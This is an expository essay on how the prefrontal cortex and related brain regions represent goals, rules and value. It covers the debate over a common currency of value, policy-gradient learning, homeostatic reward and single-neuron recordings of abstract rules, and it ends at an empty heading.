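# How brains represent goals and value, and what this suggests about the objectives of artificial learners

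## Goals, rules and value signals in the brain

Behaviour is goal-directed when an animal or a person adjusts it to the outcome they want. For example, a goal-directed rat stops pressing a lever for food once it has eaten its fill of that food, whereas a rat acting from habit keeps pressing. Neuroscientists have looked for the basis of goal-directed behaviour mainly in the prefrontal cortex (PFC), the front part of the frontal lobes. Some hold that the PFC maintains goals and task rules and compares options on a single scale of value. Others find that goals and preferences involve many regions and shift with the situation. This disagreement is also relevant to artificial learners, since a system that learns many tasks could develop a single objective or a collection of separate objectives.

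### The parts of the prefrontal cortex

Anatomists do not fully agree on where the PFC ends. In *The prefrontal cortex*, Levy (2023) finds a fault in each of the usual criteria. Defining the PFC by its position at the front of the brain leaves its borders on the underside and inner surface vague. The anatomist Korbinian Brodmann defined it by a thick fourth layer of cells, which excludes the rear parts of the orbital and ventromedial areas. Defining it by input from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, is too broad, because the mediodorsal thalamus also projects to premotor, parietal and temporal cortex. Levy combines cell structure with connections, and suspects that a definition by function would be better still.

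Research on goals and value often focuses on four parts of the prefrontal cortex (PFC), including the lateral PFC and the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). The lateral PFC covers the outer side of the frontal lobe and connects mainly with areas that combine several senses. Researchers link it to attention, working memory, reasoning and planning. The OFC lies on the underside of the lobe, above the eyes. It receives input about sight, taste, smell and touch, and many of its neurons vary their firing with the value of what is on offer. In *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, Barack (2025) describes two leading theories of the OFC. Value theorists think it represents how much each option is worth, while task-state theorists think it represents the structure of the task, a kind of map of the states an animal can be in and how one leads to another.

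The ventromedial PFC (vmPFC) is the lower middle part and overlaps the medial OFC. It is where human imaging most often finds value signals, and Klein-Flügge, Bongioanni and Rushworth (2022), in *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, say it translates values into choices. The anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) runs along the inner surface, above the band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Parts of it lack the fourth cell layer, but *The role of the medial prefrontal cortex in cognition, ageing and dementia* notes that it can still be counted as prefrontal because it receives input from the mediodorsal thalamus. Klein-Flügge and colleagues link its upper part to deciding whether to continue or abandon a course of action. Activity there reflects value over several time spans at once. For example, a fruit tree may have been a good place to feed for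 two days but a poor one for months, and an animal with both estimates can tell a brief peak from a lasting improvement.

The effects of brain damage provide a rough check on this map. Levy associates damage to the orbital and ventromedial prefrontal cortex with apathy, blunted emotion and socially disinhibited behaviour, and damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex with problems with working memory, mental flexibility and planning.

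Other brain structures perform some of the PFC's functions, including signalling value. Larval zebrafish have no frontal cortex, as Klein-Flügge and colleagues point out, but they still switch between hunting where food is and exploring for more. This switching depends on a cluster of serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem. In mammals, dopamine neurons in the midbrain also carry value signals, as does the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that receives extensive input from the PFC.

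### Two juices and a changing rule

An imaginary experiment, modelled on tasks neurophysiologists use, can introduce the basic terms. A monkey sits before a screen. Green squares on one side stand for drops of grape juice, and red squares on the other stand for drops of diluted cranberry juice. The monkey chooses by moving its eyes. When the screen has a white frame, the monkey gets the juice it looks toward; when the frame is black, it gets the juice on the opposite side. On one trial, the monkey is offered two drops of grape on the left and three of cranberry on the right, and it chooses the grape.

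Its *goal* is the outcome or task it is currently set to bring about, here the arrival of two drops of grape juice. Koszeghy and Passecker (2026), in *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, use the word more narrowly, for the animal's internal representation of an outcome while the animal pursues it. It seems safer to use "goal" for the outcome itself, because how the brain represents the outcome is in dispute.

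A *rule* is a mapping from situations to responses that holds for the current task, such as "look toward the juice you want" under the white frame and "look away from it" under the black one. The goal can stay the same while the rule changes, and vice versa. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) describe a rat in a maze that prefers routes to food when hungry and routes to water when thirsty, though the maze has not changed. They define a goal formally as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations.

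*Subjective value* is how much an option is worth to the chooser. Experimenters infer it by offering a monkey two juices and varying the amounts until it chooses each half of the time. Suppose this happens with one drop of grape juice and two of cranberry. If value grows in proportion to volume, two drops of grape are worth four of cranberry, so the monkey chooses them over three drops of cranberry.

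A *common currency* extends this to unlike goods. It is one scale on which juice, nuts and a shorter wait all have a value, with magnitudes and not only ranks. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* illustrates the need for one with the choice between taking a lunch break and reading on. For picking the better of two certain options, a ranking would do. Magnitudes matter once the monkey has to trade things off. Offer it a 50 percent chance of the two grape drops against three certain drops of cranberry: on the scale above the gamble is worth two cranberry drops on average, so a monkey that maximizes average value takes the cranberry. A bare ranking of the juices leaves that choice open. (Theorists dispute whether a chooser has to represent value at all.)

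A *policy* is a mapping from situations to action probabilities, such as "white frame, two green squares left, three red squares right: look left nine times in ten". A rule is part of the task, so it can change before the animal's policy does, as when the frame turns black and the monkey still looks left for the grape. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error from reward. In that field, the value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from then on. Many algorithms learn these values first and derive a policy from them, while others adjust the policy directly, without storing what each option is worth. A monkey that stored no values could choose between juices as consistently as one that computed them, and an observer who saw only their choices could not easily tell which was which.

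Barack quotes Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, a leading value theorist, as saying that value in economic choice and value in learning theory have in principle nothing to do with each other. Evidence that an animal can learn which object brings food without a particular brain region may therefore not settle whether that region helps it choose between two familiar juices.

### Miller and Cohen's theory of prefrontal control

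The standard account of how the prefrontal cortex represents goals comes from Miller and Cohen (2001), *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*. Miller and Cohen assume that pathways from stimuli to responses compete for control of behaviour, and that the most practised one wins by default. The prefrontal cortex matters when the practised response is the wrong one. Its neurons maintain a pattern of activity that represents the goal and the means to achieve it. This pattern sends extra excitation, called *bias signals*, to other parts of the brain, which allows a weak pathway to win over a strong one.

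Miller and Cohen give the example of a pedestrian who grew up looking left before crossing the road and is now in England. The kerb alone triggers a look to the left. Signs of being in England activate a prefrontal pattern that favours the pathway from "kerb" to "look right". If that activity lapses, the pedestrian looks left again. With enough repetition, the new pathway grows strong enough to work without prefrontal support. In the juice task, a monkey with long practice under the white frame would need the same kind of support each time the frame turned black.

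A small neural network makes the mechanism explicit. It models the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word in ink of another colour, say GREEN in red ink, and must either read the word or name the ink:

1. Colour units and word units each feed their own intermediate units, and both pathways converge on the responses "red" and "green".
2. The connections on the word pathway are stronger, to mimic a lifetime of reading, so without instructions the network responds "green".
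3. Two control units, one for each task, stand in for the PFC. Activating the colour unit adds input to the intermediate units on the colour pathway, and the response becomes "red".

The control units never transmit the colour or the word. Miller and Cohen describe the PFC as modulatory rather than transmissive, and compare it to a railway operator who sets the switches while the trains run on tracks elsewhere. This fits the finding that patients with frontal damage can often still perform the parts of an action but fail to coordinate them. One patient making coffee stirred it before adding the cream. It also fits results from the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which patients with prefrontal damage learn to sort cards by an initial rule, such as colour, but fail to adapt when the rule changes.

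The theory would explain little if a second controller had to select the right pattern of prefrontal activity, so Miller and Cohen propose that the brain learns to select it. Dopamine neurons fire when reward is better than expected, and this signal could strengthen whichever prefrontal pattern was active when a behaviour succeeded. It could also open a gate that lets new goals in, as when someone walking to work notices a banknote on the pavement. Miller and Cohen consider this account plausible based on simulations, but leave open whether it can explain the full range of human flexibility.

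Miller and Cohen's theory is less specific about goals than its reputation suggests. They call the same sort of prefrontal activity pattern a "goal", "rule" or "attentional template", depending on whether it biases intended outcomes, courses of action or sensory processing. They claim that the prefrontal cortex (PFC) combines the properties their theory requires in a way suited to control, not that it alone has them. They also doubt that different classes of information occupy separate modules within the PFC.

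Koszeghy and Passecker instead propose three connected loops between frontal cortex and striatum, one each for goals, strategies and actions. In their scheme, the striatum keeps the animal engaged in what it has selected, and the prefrontal cortex prompts a switch. In a two-juice task, a ventromedial and orbitofrontal loop would select grape juice, another loop would pick out the green squares, and a motor loop would choose the side. Koszeghy and Passecker note that the experiments behind this example recorded and manipulated only the orbitofrontal cortex, so most of the scheme remains untested in this task.

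### Carrying information and using it

A neuron that fires more whenever a monkey is seeking grape juice might represent that goal. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) sorts the evidence for such claims into four kinds. A neural response is *sensitive* to a feature if it carries information about that feature, *specific* if the feature accounts for most of the variation in the response, *invariant* if it stays the same when other features change, and *functional* if later processing uses it.

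They measure sensitivity as $I(s;r)/H(s)$, where $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about the feature $s$ and $I(s;r)$ is the amount by which knowing the response $r$ reduces it. The ratio ranges from 0 to 1. If grape and cranberry are equally likely to be the goal, $H(s)$ is one bit. A neuron whose high or low firing matches the goal on 75 percent of trials, with errors equally common both ways, removes about 0.19 bits, so its sensitivity is about 0.19 and most of the uncertainty remains.

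It can also reflect the wrong variable. If the grape is always on the left under a white frame, a neuron that seems to track the goal might be tracking the side, the green squares or the coming eye movement. Swapping the sides, changing the frame and using a second symbol for grape would distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter also cannot set a monkey's goal directly, as they can the squares on a screen, and has to infer it from the monkey's choices. Errors in that inference carry over into every measure based on it.

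A brain signal may carry clear information about a goal and still have no effect on behaviour. Pohl and colleagues mention activity that spills over into an area with no part in the task, and activity in areas that only monitor what the animal is doing. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) argues that claims about representation are ultimately claims about causal structure. The field does not apply this standard consistently. Favela and Machery surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers for *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023). The respondents were unsure which kinds of brain activity count as representations, and they preferred plainer causal descriptions of how the brain reacts to a stimulus.

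### What each method measures

Single-neuron recording uses fine electrodes to detect the electrical spikes of individual cells with millisecond precision. It can show which variables affect a cell's firingLinked to them, although many prefrontal cells respond to combinations of variables (mixed selectivity), which makes them hard to label individually. The electrodes sample a tiny share of the brain, and most recordings come from animals.

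Functional MRI (fMRI) covers the whole brain, in people as well as animals, but it measures blood oxygen rather than neural firing. The signal lags neural activity by seconds, and each point in the image combines signals from a great many neurons. If one group of cells responded to grape juice and another group, intermingled with the first, responded to cranberry juice, fMRI could show a single response to juice. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* reports a researcher's warning that the signals such techniques detect may have little to do with how the brain processes the information.

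Researchers can apply a decoder, which is a statistical classifier, to either kind of data. They train it on some trials to predict the goal from the pattern of activity, then test it on trials they held back. Accuracy above chance shows that the pattern carries information about the goal or something correlated with it. Failure is less informative, because the information may be present in a form that the classifier cannot detect. Accurate decoding also does not show that the brain uses the information. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* describes task information as abundant at many scales, from single neurons to brain-wide networks, so finding some in a given region is not very surprising.

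Researchers can test whether the brain uses a signal to guide behaviour by removing, temporarily silencing or stimulating tissue and observing how behaviour changes. Klein-Flügge and colleagues describe an experiment that combines this approach with imaging. Monkeys chose among three options whose values drifted, with only two on offer at a time. fMRI activity in the upper ACC followed the value of the best alternative to the current choice, even when that alternative was not on offer. The experimenters then disrupted the area with ultrasound, and the monkeys' switching came to depend more on the worse alternative. This is much better evidence that the brain uses the signal than imaging alone, though an intervention can also disturb connected areas, and a brain may compensate for a part it has lost.

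### Where a goal is, and how many contexts share it

Researchers tend to conflate two questions about goal and value signals. The first is whether a signal sits in one region, which makes it *localized*, or in many. The second is whether one representation serves many contexts or each context has its own. A representation is *centralized* if the brain reuses it across contexts and choice depends on it. The answers can combine in all four ways. For example, if the monkey sometimes chooses between nuts instead of juices, it could use one value representation for both kinds of choice or a separate one for each, and in either case the signals could sit in one region or in many.

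| | One representation, reused across contexts | Separate representations for separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| **One region** | A patch of OFC holds one value scale, and the monkey's choices depend on it for juices and nuts alike. | The same patch holds one code for the value of juices and an unrelated code for the value of nuts. |
| **Many regions** | OFC, striatum and parietal cortex share one scale, and both kinds of choice depend on it. | Juice choices depend on one set of regions and nut choices on another, with no scale in common. |

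Value signals in a dozen regions would thus be compatible with a common currency, and a single region that responds to every kind of reward might still hold several unrelated codes. Miller and Cohen's theory is mainly about the broad location of control. It places control in the PFC, but this does not settle whether the pattern for "get the grape juice" is the same under the white frame and the black one.

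Researchers can test whether value signals in different contexts share a format by training a decoder on trials from one context and applying it to another. If a decoder trained on the values of juices also predicts the values of nuts, the two share at least part of a code. To call that code centralized, researchers would also need to show that intervening on it changes both kinds of choice.

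## Theoretical arguments for and against a single scale of value

Many researchers expected to find a shared code for value partly because they could not see how an animal could make choices without one. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, calls this the "How else?" argument. Critics have answered it by describing agents that choose without a common scale.

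### The "how else?" argument

A chooser that compares $n$ goods on a single scale stores $n$ values. If it instead stores an exchange rate for every pair of goods, it needs $n(n-1)/2$ rates. For ten goods, that is 10 values or 45 rates, and an eleventh good adds one value or ten rates. A single scale also takes less updating. If one of ten foods stops being nourishing, the chooser revises one value instead of nine rates.

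The count of 45 exchange rates is weaker support for a single scale than it seems, because if the rates are consistent, only nine of them are independent. If a drop of grape juice is worth two of cranberry and a drop of cranberry is worth three of apple, then a drop of grape must be worth six of apple, and the chooser can work this out when it needs to. It could store nine rates, all expressed in drops of grape juice, but that would already be a common scale. The real alternative to a scale is therefore a way of choosing that needs no exchange rates. The "how else?" argument shows that a scale is an efficient way to make consistent trade-offs, but it does not show whether animals make consistent trade-offs or whether evolution produced the efficient method.

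Even perfectly consistent choices would not prove that the brain computes values on a single scale. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that people may choose only *as if* they computed and compared values. His example was a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry but may know none. Hayden and Niv (2021) recall this argument in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They complain that neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices, turned a description of behaviour into a claim about how the brain produces it.

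### Hayden and Niv's case against value

Hayden and Niv claim that the brain does not, by default, represent value and use it to make choices. They define value as a single number for the worth of an item, on a scale that covers goods of every type. The number must belong to the option itself, and not merely reflect how it compares with the other options. They mean the worth of one reward, not value as learning theorists use the term. They accept that the brain may compute values when it has to, but a very thirsty person can choose an orange over a car without computing the value of either.

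Hayden and Niv also doubt that a stored value exists for experimenters to measure. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people give inconsistent answers when asked in different ways what something is worth. They concluded that people construct preferences when asked, instead of looking them up. A defender of value could reply that an apple's worth really does change with the question, or with whether the person has just eaten an orange. Hayden and Niv think this defence risks circularity, since a value that may vary with any recent event can fit any choice. Value neurons would also be hard to identify. To distinguish a neuron that tracks value from one that tracks preference, an experimenter would need a case where the two differ, but experimenters infer value from preference.

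Hayden and Niv's main example of choice without value is the *priority heuristic*. The chooser compares options on one attribute, stops if the difference is large enough, and otherwise moves on to the next attribute. Consider someone who compares flats by rent and moves on to size only if the rents differ by less than 200 a month:

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 40 m² |
| B | 1,050 | 50 m² |
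| C | 1,200 | 60 m² |

The rents for A and B are close, so she takes B, which is larger. She takes C over B for the same reason. But A is 300 cheaper than C, so she takes A over C. Her preferences form a cycle, so giving each flat one fixed number could not reproduce them. She also never decides how much rent a square metre is worth. People do show some intransitive preferences of this kind, and Hayden and Niv favour the heuristic partly because it explains several of them.

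A process like this can still produce signals that correlate with value. Hayden and Niv describe how honeybees choose a nest site. Sites differ on about 20 dimensions, and each scout samples only three or four of them, and does so poorly. The scout then reports its impression to the swarm, and the sites compete for supporters until one wins. The strength of a scout's report correlates weakly with the site's quality, even though no bee has worked out the site's overall value.

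Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further and argue that people sometimes *have* to use heuristics because their values share no common scale. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10; the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. Walasek and Brown hold that there is no general "academic quality" that determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. The selectors can compare the candidates as researchers or as teachers, using what Walasek and Brown call *covering values*, standards that apply in a particular context. A preference reversal may then mean only that people have switched to a different covering value.

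Where several covering values matter at once, a chooser can still rank the options on each and count the wins, but this can produce another circle. Suppose three criteria rank three candidates as ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B on two criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem generalizes the problem by showing that no method of combining separate rankings into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Walasek and Brown therefore expect inconsistency to be normal. However, their account doesn't explain how a heuristic such as the priority heuristic gets the order in which it considers the criteria. They concede that, for preferences, no higher value exists to determine that order, and say only that it must come from somewhere else.

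### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Heuristics explain how someone might choose between flats, but animals also learn from reward, and standard models of that learning estimate values. Hayden and Niv propose instead that the brain learns a policy directly. *Policy-gradient* methods do this by making actions more likely when they turn out well.

An agent repeatedly chooses between options A and B, which always pay $r_A$ and $r_B$. It stores one number, $h$, its preference for A over B, and chooses A with probability

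$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h}}.$$

After each choice it compares the reward $r$ with a baseline $b$, which here is the average reward under its current policy, $b = p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$. It then changes its preference by

$$\Delta h = \alpha\,(r-b)\times\begin{cases}1-p & \text{if it chose A}\\ -p & \text{if it chose B}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a small learning rate. This is the two-option case of REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient rule. Substituting for $b$ gives a change of $\alpha(1-p)^2(r_A-r_B)$ after choosing A and $\alpha p^2(r_A-r_B)$ after choosing B. Weighting these by how often the agent makes each choice gives the expected change:

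$$E[\Delta h] = \alpha\,p\,(1-p)\,(r_A-r_B).$$

Only the difference between the rewards remains. Say the agent starts undecided, with $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. If the options pay 1 and 0.5, the baseline is 0.75. Choosing A brings 0.25 more than the baseline, and choosing B brings 0.25 less. Either way, $h$ rises by 0.0125. If the options pay 10 and 9.5, the baseline is 9.75, the two discrepancies are again 0.25, and $h$ again rises by 0.0125. The two agents learn the same policy, and nobody could tell from $h$ which rewards had trained it. (Without a baseline, the expected change would be the same, but single steps would be much larger and noisier for the agent with the larger rewards.)

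Even the difference is hard to recover, because with a small learning rate, a gap of 0.5 over 100 trials produces about the same preference as a gap of 0.05 over 1,000. Hayden and Niv give a starker example where four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner of this general kind may end up always choosing the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights don't show that the fourth action was just as good or that the second was better than the first.

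The baseline does retain some information about reward. It is near 0.75 for one agent and 9.75 for the other, and it approaches A's reward as the policy settles on A. Hayden and Niv say that action values cannot be gleaned from any part of such a learner, which is slightly too strong for that final state, but the baseline never represents B's value separately.

A learner like this should make mistakes when it carries its preferences into a new pairing. It may favour an option worth 1 that was the better of its old pair over an option worth 9.5 that was the worse of its old pair. Hayden and Niv cite a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues that found something similar in people. Participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two other options lost less often. When they later chose between options from different pairs, they tended to prefer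 the one that had lost less often to the one that had won less often, although the latter was worth more.

This result fits policy learning well, but it could have other explanations. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* attributes such context effects to a mixture of the objective reward and a reward that people generate internally. It also cites a study in which the context effect shrank when participants sometimes had to rate how much reward they expected from an option. People seem able to retain absolute amounts when they attend to them, which an agent with only $h$ could not do.

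Some evidence also comes from animals. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* modelled how nine mice learned to collect a reward that followed a cue after a delay. A REINFORCE-type model fitted their behaviour significantly better than a value-learning model with the same number of free parameters. However, this compares only two models on one simple task, and it is disputed whether a REINFORCE learner really works without value.

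### Sripada's reply

Sripada defends a common currency by allowing that it might operate in more places. His definition also requires magnitudes, and he treats the currency's existence as an empirical claim that could be false in some domains.

Sripada answers the policy-gradient argument by saying that a common currency can work in the learning phase instead of the decision phase. A policy-gradient agent consults no values when it acts, but it adjusts its policy according to how much reward followed. That amount is a single number that has magnitude and combines rewards as different as food and safety. Sripada concludes that all reinforcement-learning algorithms use a common currency but differ in when they use it. He adds that an optimal policy itself conveys information about value, since it tells the agent which actions maximize value. This point is weaker, because a policy can identify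 the best action without showing how much better it is than the alternatives.

A currency can also compare systems instead of options. For example, one system in the brain might plan ahead and rate option A at 12 and option B at 4, while another has learned a policy that only selects B. The brain cannot compare these outputs directly because they are in different formats. Sripada suggests that it instead chooses which system to follow, based on each one's past accuracy, speed and demands on effort. He calls the basis for this choice a *meta-level* currency. In support, he cites experiments by Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman in which people planned more when the stakes were higher, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. A rule of planning more whenever the stakes rise would not produce that pattern.

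Sripada treats heuristics in the same way. He concedes that someone using the priority heuristic does not choose *directly* based on the options' values. But people switch heuristics to suit the problem, and Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths found that a model in which people learn the value of each strategy explained this switching better than simpler models. If that is right, it could fill the gap in Walasek and Brown's account, because people could learn which criteria to consider first. Sripada does not regard the evidence as decisive.

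However, a meta-level currency is a much weaker conclusion than the one the "how else?" argument was meant to support, because a brain could compare strategies on one scale and still have no scale for comparing juice and nuts. To learn which strategies work, the brain also needs some measure of how well things turned out across different kinds of goods, so the meta-level reply depends on the learning-phase reply.

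Sripada's last distinction, between *axiomatic* utility and a *mechanistic* currency, bears on inconsistent choices. Utility in economics is usually axiomatic: if someone's preferences meet certain conditions of consistency, a utility function exists that summarizes them. Inconsistent preferences rule out such a function. A mechanistic currency is a quantity in the chooser's head that causes the choice. The process that computes it may well be sensitive to context, so someone with such a currency could still choose inconsistently.

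In his example, which also involves job candidates, A has the better personality and B the better work ethic, and people choose each about half the time. Adding a third candidate, S, who is much like A, roughly halves how often people choose A and leaves B's share about the same. In a model called multialternative decision field theory, attention moves at random between the two attributes, and each candidate accumulates advantages until one reaches a threshold and is chosen. B gains when attention is on work ethic, while A and S both gain when it is on personality, and noise decides between them. As a result, B gets about 50 percent of the choices and A and S get about 25 percent each.

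This is a good answer to the claim that context effects alone refute a common currency. It is a weaker answer to Hayden and Niv, who require a value that belongs to the option itself, because in the model A's total depends on the options it is compared with. The scale exists only for the choice at hand, which is close to what Lichtenstein and Slovic meant by a constructed preference.

### Does a currency used only in learning answer the critics?

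Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, arrive independently at much the same point about learning. In general, REINFORCE multiplies each update by the *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The return is a one-sample estimate of the action's value. In the two-option example, it equalled the immediate reward because each choice ended the episode. In a maze the two differ, because the correct turn at the first junction may bring no reward until several turns later. An agent that learned from immediate reward alone would generally settle on a worse policy. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that the popularity of simple two-option tasks has made policy learning look more value-free than it is.

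The values in a policy learner have been called "volatile" because the agent computes them after an episode, uses them to adjust its policy and then discards them. To do this, it has to remember the whole episode, whereas a value-based learner can update after every step. Policy learning is therefore not clearly the simpler hypothesis.

The learning-phase reply therefore refutes the claim that policy learners do without value altogether. Hayden and Niv had largely granted this already, since they note that adding up different kinds of reward presupposes a common currency. But their thesis was about what the brain represents and uses when it chooses, and anyone who makes the reply concedes that thesis for any behaviour that a learned policy controls. If we freeze the policy in the example above and remove the reward signal, the agent will go on choosing A exactly as before. Such a currency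 might be shared across every context in which the agent learns, but it would not count as a centralized representation of value, because the agent's current choices would not depend on it.

A learned policy probably doesn't explain all choices either. A sated rat can stop pressing a lever for food before any press has gone unrewarded, whereas a policy trained on past rewards would keep it pressing. The rat's brain must therefore register, when the rat chooses, that the food has lost its appeal. This signal need not be a magnitude on a common scale, since it only has to mark the food as unwanted for now. A graded trade-off between goods the animal had never had to choose between would be stronger evidence for a common scale, because neither a learned policy nor a simple ranking would produce it.

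A currency used in learning should appear when outcomes arrive, while one used in decisions should appear when the animal sees its options and should affect its choice. A value signal that follows the outcome would therefore support Sripada's wider thesis without contradicting Hayden and Niv.

Some theorists reject the shared premise that behaviour is about maximizing reward. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* reports solving a benchmark learning problem with an agent that had no value function and acted to fulfil its learned expectations. Sripada acknowledges such theories as rivals but notes that researchers dispute whether they avoid value or just rename it.

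### Value as distance from a goal

A learner that uses a single currency of value during learning needs rewards to learn from. A programmer can specify these for an artificial learner, but an animal has to work out for itself how good an outcome is, such as the taste of an apple. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox". A hamburger is worth less to someone who is full, nervous before an exam or vegetarian, which is hard to explain if evolution fixed the value of basic rewards.

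Their solution builds on Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, who defined reward as an outcome's ability to restore the body's internal balance. The animal has a current state $\theta$ and a desired state $\theta^*$, or *setpoint*, each with several dimensions such as satiety and hydration. The distance between them is

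$$\delta = \Big(\sum_i |\theta_i-\theta_i^*|^k\Big)^{1/k},$$

and the reward of an action is the amount by which it shortens that distance, $\delta_t - \delta_{t+1}$. Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea from bodily needs to goals such as financial security or professional status.

Suppose a monkey is 1 unit short of food and 3 units short of water, and $k = 2$, which gives ordinary straight-line distance. The monkey starts $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ from its setpoint. A unit of water reduces this distance to 2.24, a reward of 0.93, while a unit of food would be worth only 0.16. The second unit of water is worth 0.82 and the third 0.41. A fourth would take the monkey past its setpoint for water, a reward of −0.41. Water therefore has no fixed value, and its diminishing returns follow from how distance is measured. A preference for variety follows too, since an animal that is equally hungry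 and thirsty gains more from one unit of each than from two of either.

Juechems and Summerfield contrast this proposal with a common currency, because the brain would keep needs on separate dimensions and attend to the most pressing one. But the formula still combines those dimensions into a single distance, and the reward is a single number. With $k = 1$, a unit of food and a unit of water are worth the same as long as the animal is short of both, which is a common currency with a fixed exchange rate. As $k$ grows, the largest shortfall increasingly determines the distance, but the animal still has to measure thirst and hunger in comparable units to tell which is greater. The proposal is better understood as an account of where a common currency might come from and why its exchange rates would change with the animal's state. It gives up stable values, which Hayden and Niv also reject, but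 keeps a common scale at the time of choice.

The theory does not explain all behaviour. Animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals will drink saccharin solution, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour. The desire for money is also hard to explain, since wealth rarely seems to end it, although Juechems and Summerfield cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to stop work once they have earned a set amount, even on days when fares are plentiful.

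Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues tested this idea in *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex* by having people stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. The payoff depended on the number of whichever animal was scarcer, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. Participants gave about equal weight to the numbers on offer and to the imbalance in their zoo, as the theory predicts for people trying to balance two needs. But the payoff rule rewarded balance, so someone who cared only about the money would also have had reason to correct the imbalance.

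## Recordings of rules and goals in prefrontal neurons

When two explanations predict the same choices, as in the zoo game, recordings from neurons can sometimes distinguish between them. Most of the classic recordings in the prefrontal cortex (PFC) concern rules rather than goals, because an experimenter can use a cue to change a monkey's rule from one trial to the next.

### Neurons for "match" and "nonmatch"

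Wallis, Anderson and Miller (2001), in *Single neurons in prefrontal cortex encode abstract rules*, trained two monkeys to switch between two rules. A monkey gripped a lever and saw a sample picture, then a test picture after a 1.5-second delay. Under the *match* rule, it had to release the lever if the two pictures were the same, and under the *nonmatch* rule, if they differed. A brief cue at the start of the sample signaled which rule applied.

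A neuron that fires more on match trials might only be responding to the cue, so the experimenters gave each rule two cues from different senses. For one monkey, a drop of juice or a blue background meant "match", while no juice or a green background meant "nonmatch". A neuron counted as rule-selective only if its firing differed between the rules regardless of the cue and the picture. Of 492 neurons, 200 (41 percent) were rule-selective, with about half firing more under the match rule and half under the nonmatch rule. Only 14 percent reflected which picture the monkey had to remember.

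The activity was not preparation for a movement, because during the delay the monkey could not know whether the test picture would call for a release. It was not anticipation of reward either, since the monkey could expect the same reward under both rules. The monkeys also had not just memorized what to do with particular pictures, because they responded correctly 70 percent of the time when they first saw a new picture, against 50 percent for guessing.

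Wallis and colleagues found rule-selective neurons in every part of the PFC they recorded from. While the sample was on the screen, these neurons made up 29 percent of those in the dorsolateral PFC, 16 percent in the ventrolateral PFC and 18 percent in the orbitofrontal cortex. During the delay, the shares were 29, 24 and 23 percent, which did not differ significantly. Neurons favouring opposite rules often appeared on the same electrode.

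### Rule signals outside the prefrontal cortex

Wallis and Miller (2003), in *From Rule to Response*, compared these neurons with others in the premotor cortex, a region behind the PFC that helps prepare movements. They reasoned that if the PFC sits at the top of a hierarchy, rule signals should be stronger and earlier in the PFC, but they found the reverse. The median rule signal began 280 milliseconds after the cue in the premotor cortex and 415 milliseconds after in the PFC. The monkeys performed better during the premotor sessions, but premotor neurons still signalled the rule earlier when they compared sessions with similar performance.

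Muhammad, Wallis and Miller (2006), in *A Comparison of Abstract Rules in the Prefrontal Cortex, Premotor Cortex*, added a third monkey and two more regions: the striatum and the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area important for recognizing objects. They reused the premotor recordings and many of the prefrontal ones, so their figures for those regions are not an independent replication.

| Region | Neurons selective for the rule | For the sample picture | For the response (hold or release) |
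|---|---|---|---|
| Premotor cortex | 48% | 5% | 72% |
| Prefrontal cortex | 41% | 13% | 47% |
| Striatum | 26% | 4% | 41% |
| Inferior temporal cortex | 12% | 45% | 18% |

The PFC does not rank first in any column. Muhammad and colleagues describe it as a crossroads where information about pictures, rules and responses meets. It is the only one of the four regions with direct connections to all the others, which fits this description.

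Long training may explain why the premotor cortex signals an abstract rule first. The monkeys had been doing the task for over a year, and both papers suggest that the PFC matters most while an animal is learning a rule, with motor areas taking over as it becomes routine. That would agree with Miller and Cohen's view that well-practised behaviour needs little prefrontal support. But these recordings all came after training, so they cannot show whether the PFC's role shrank as the monkeys learned.

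### Mixed selectivity and dimensionality

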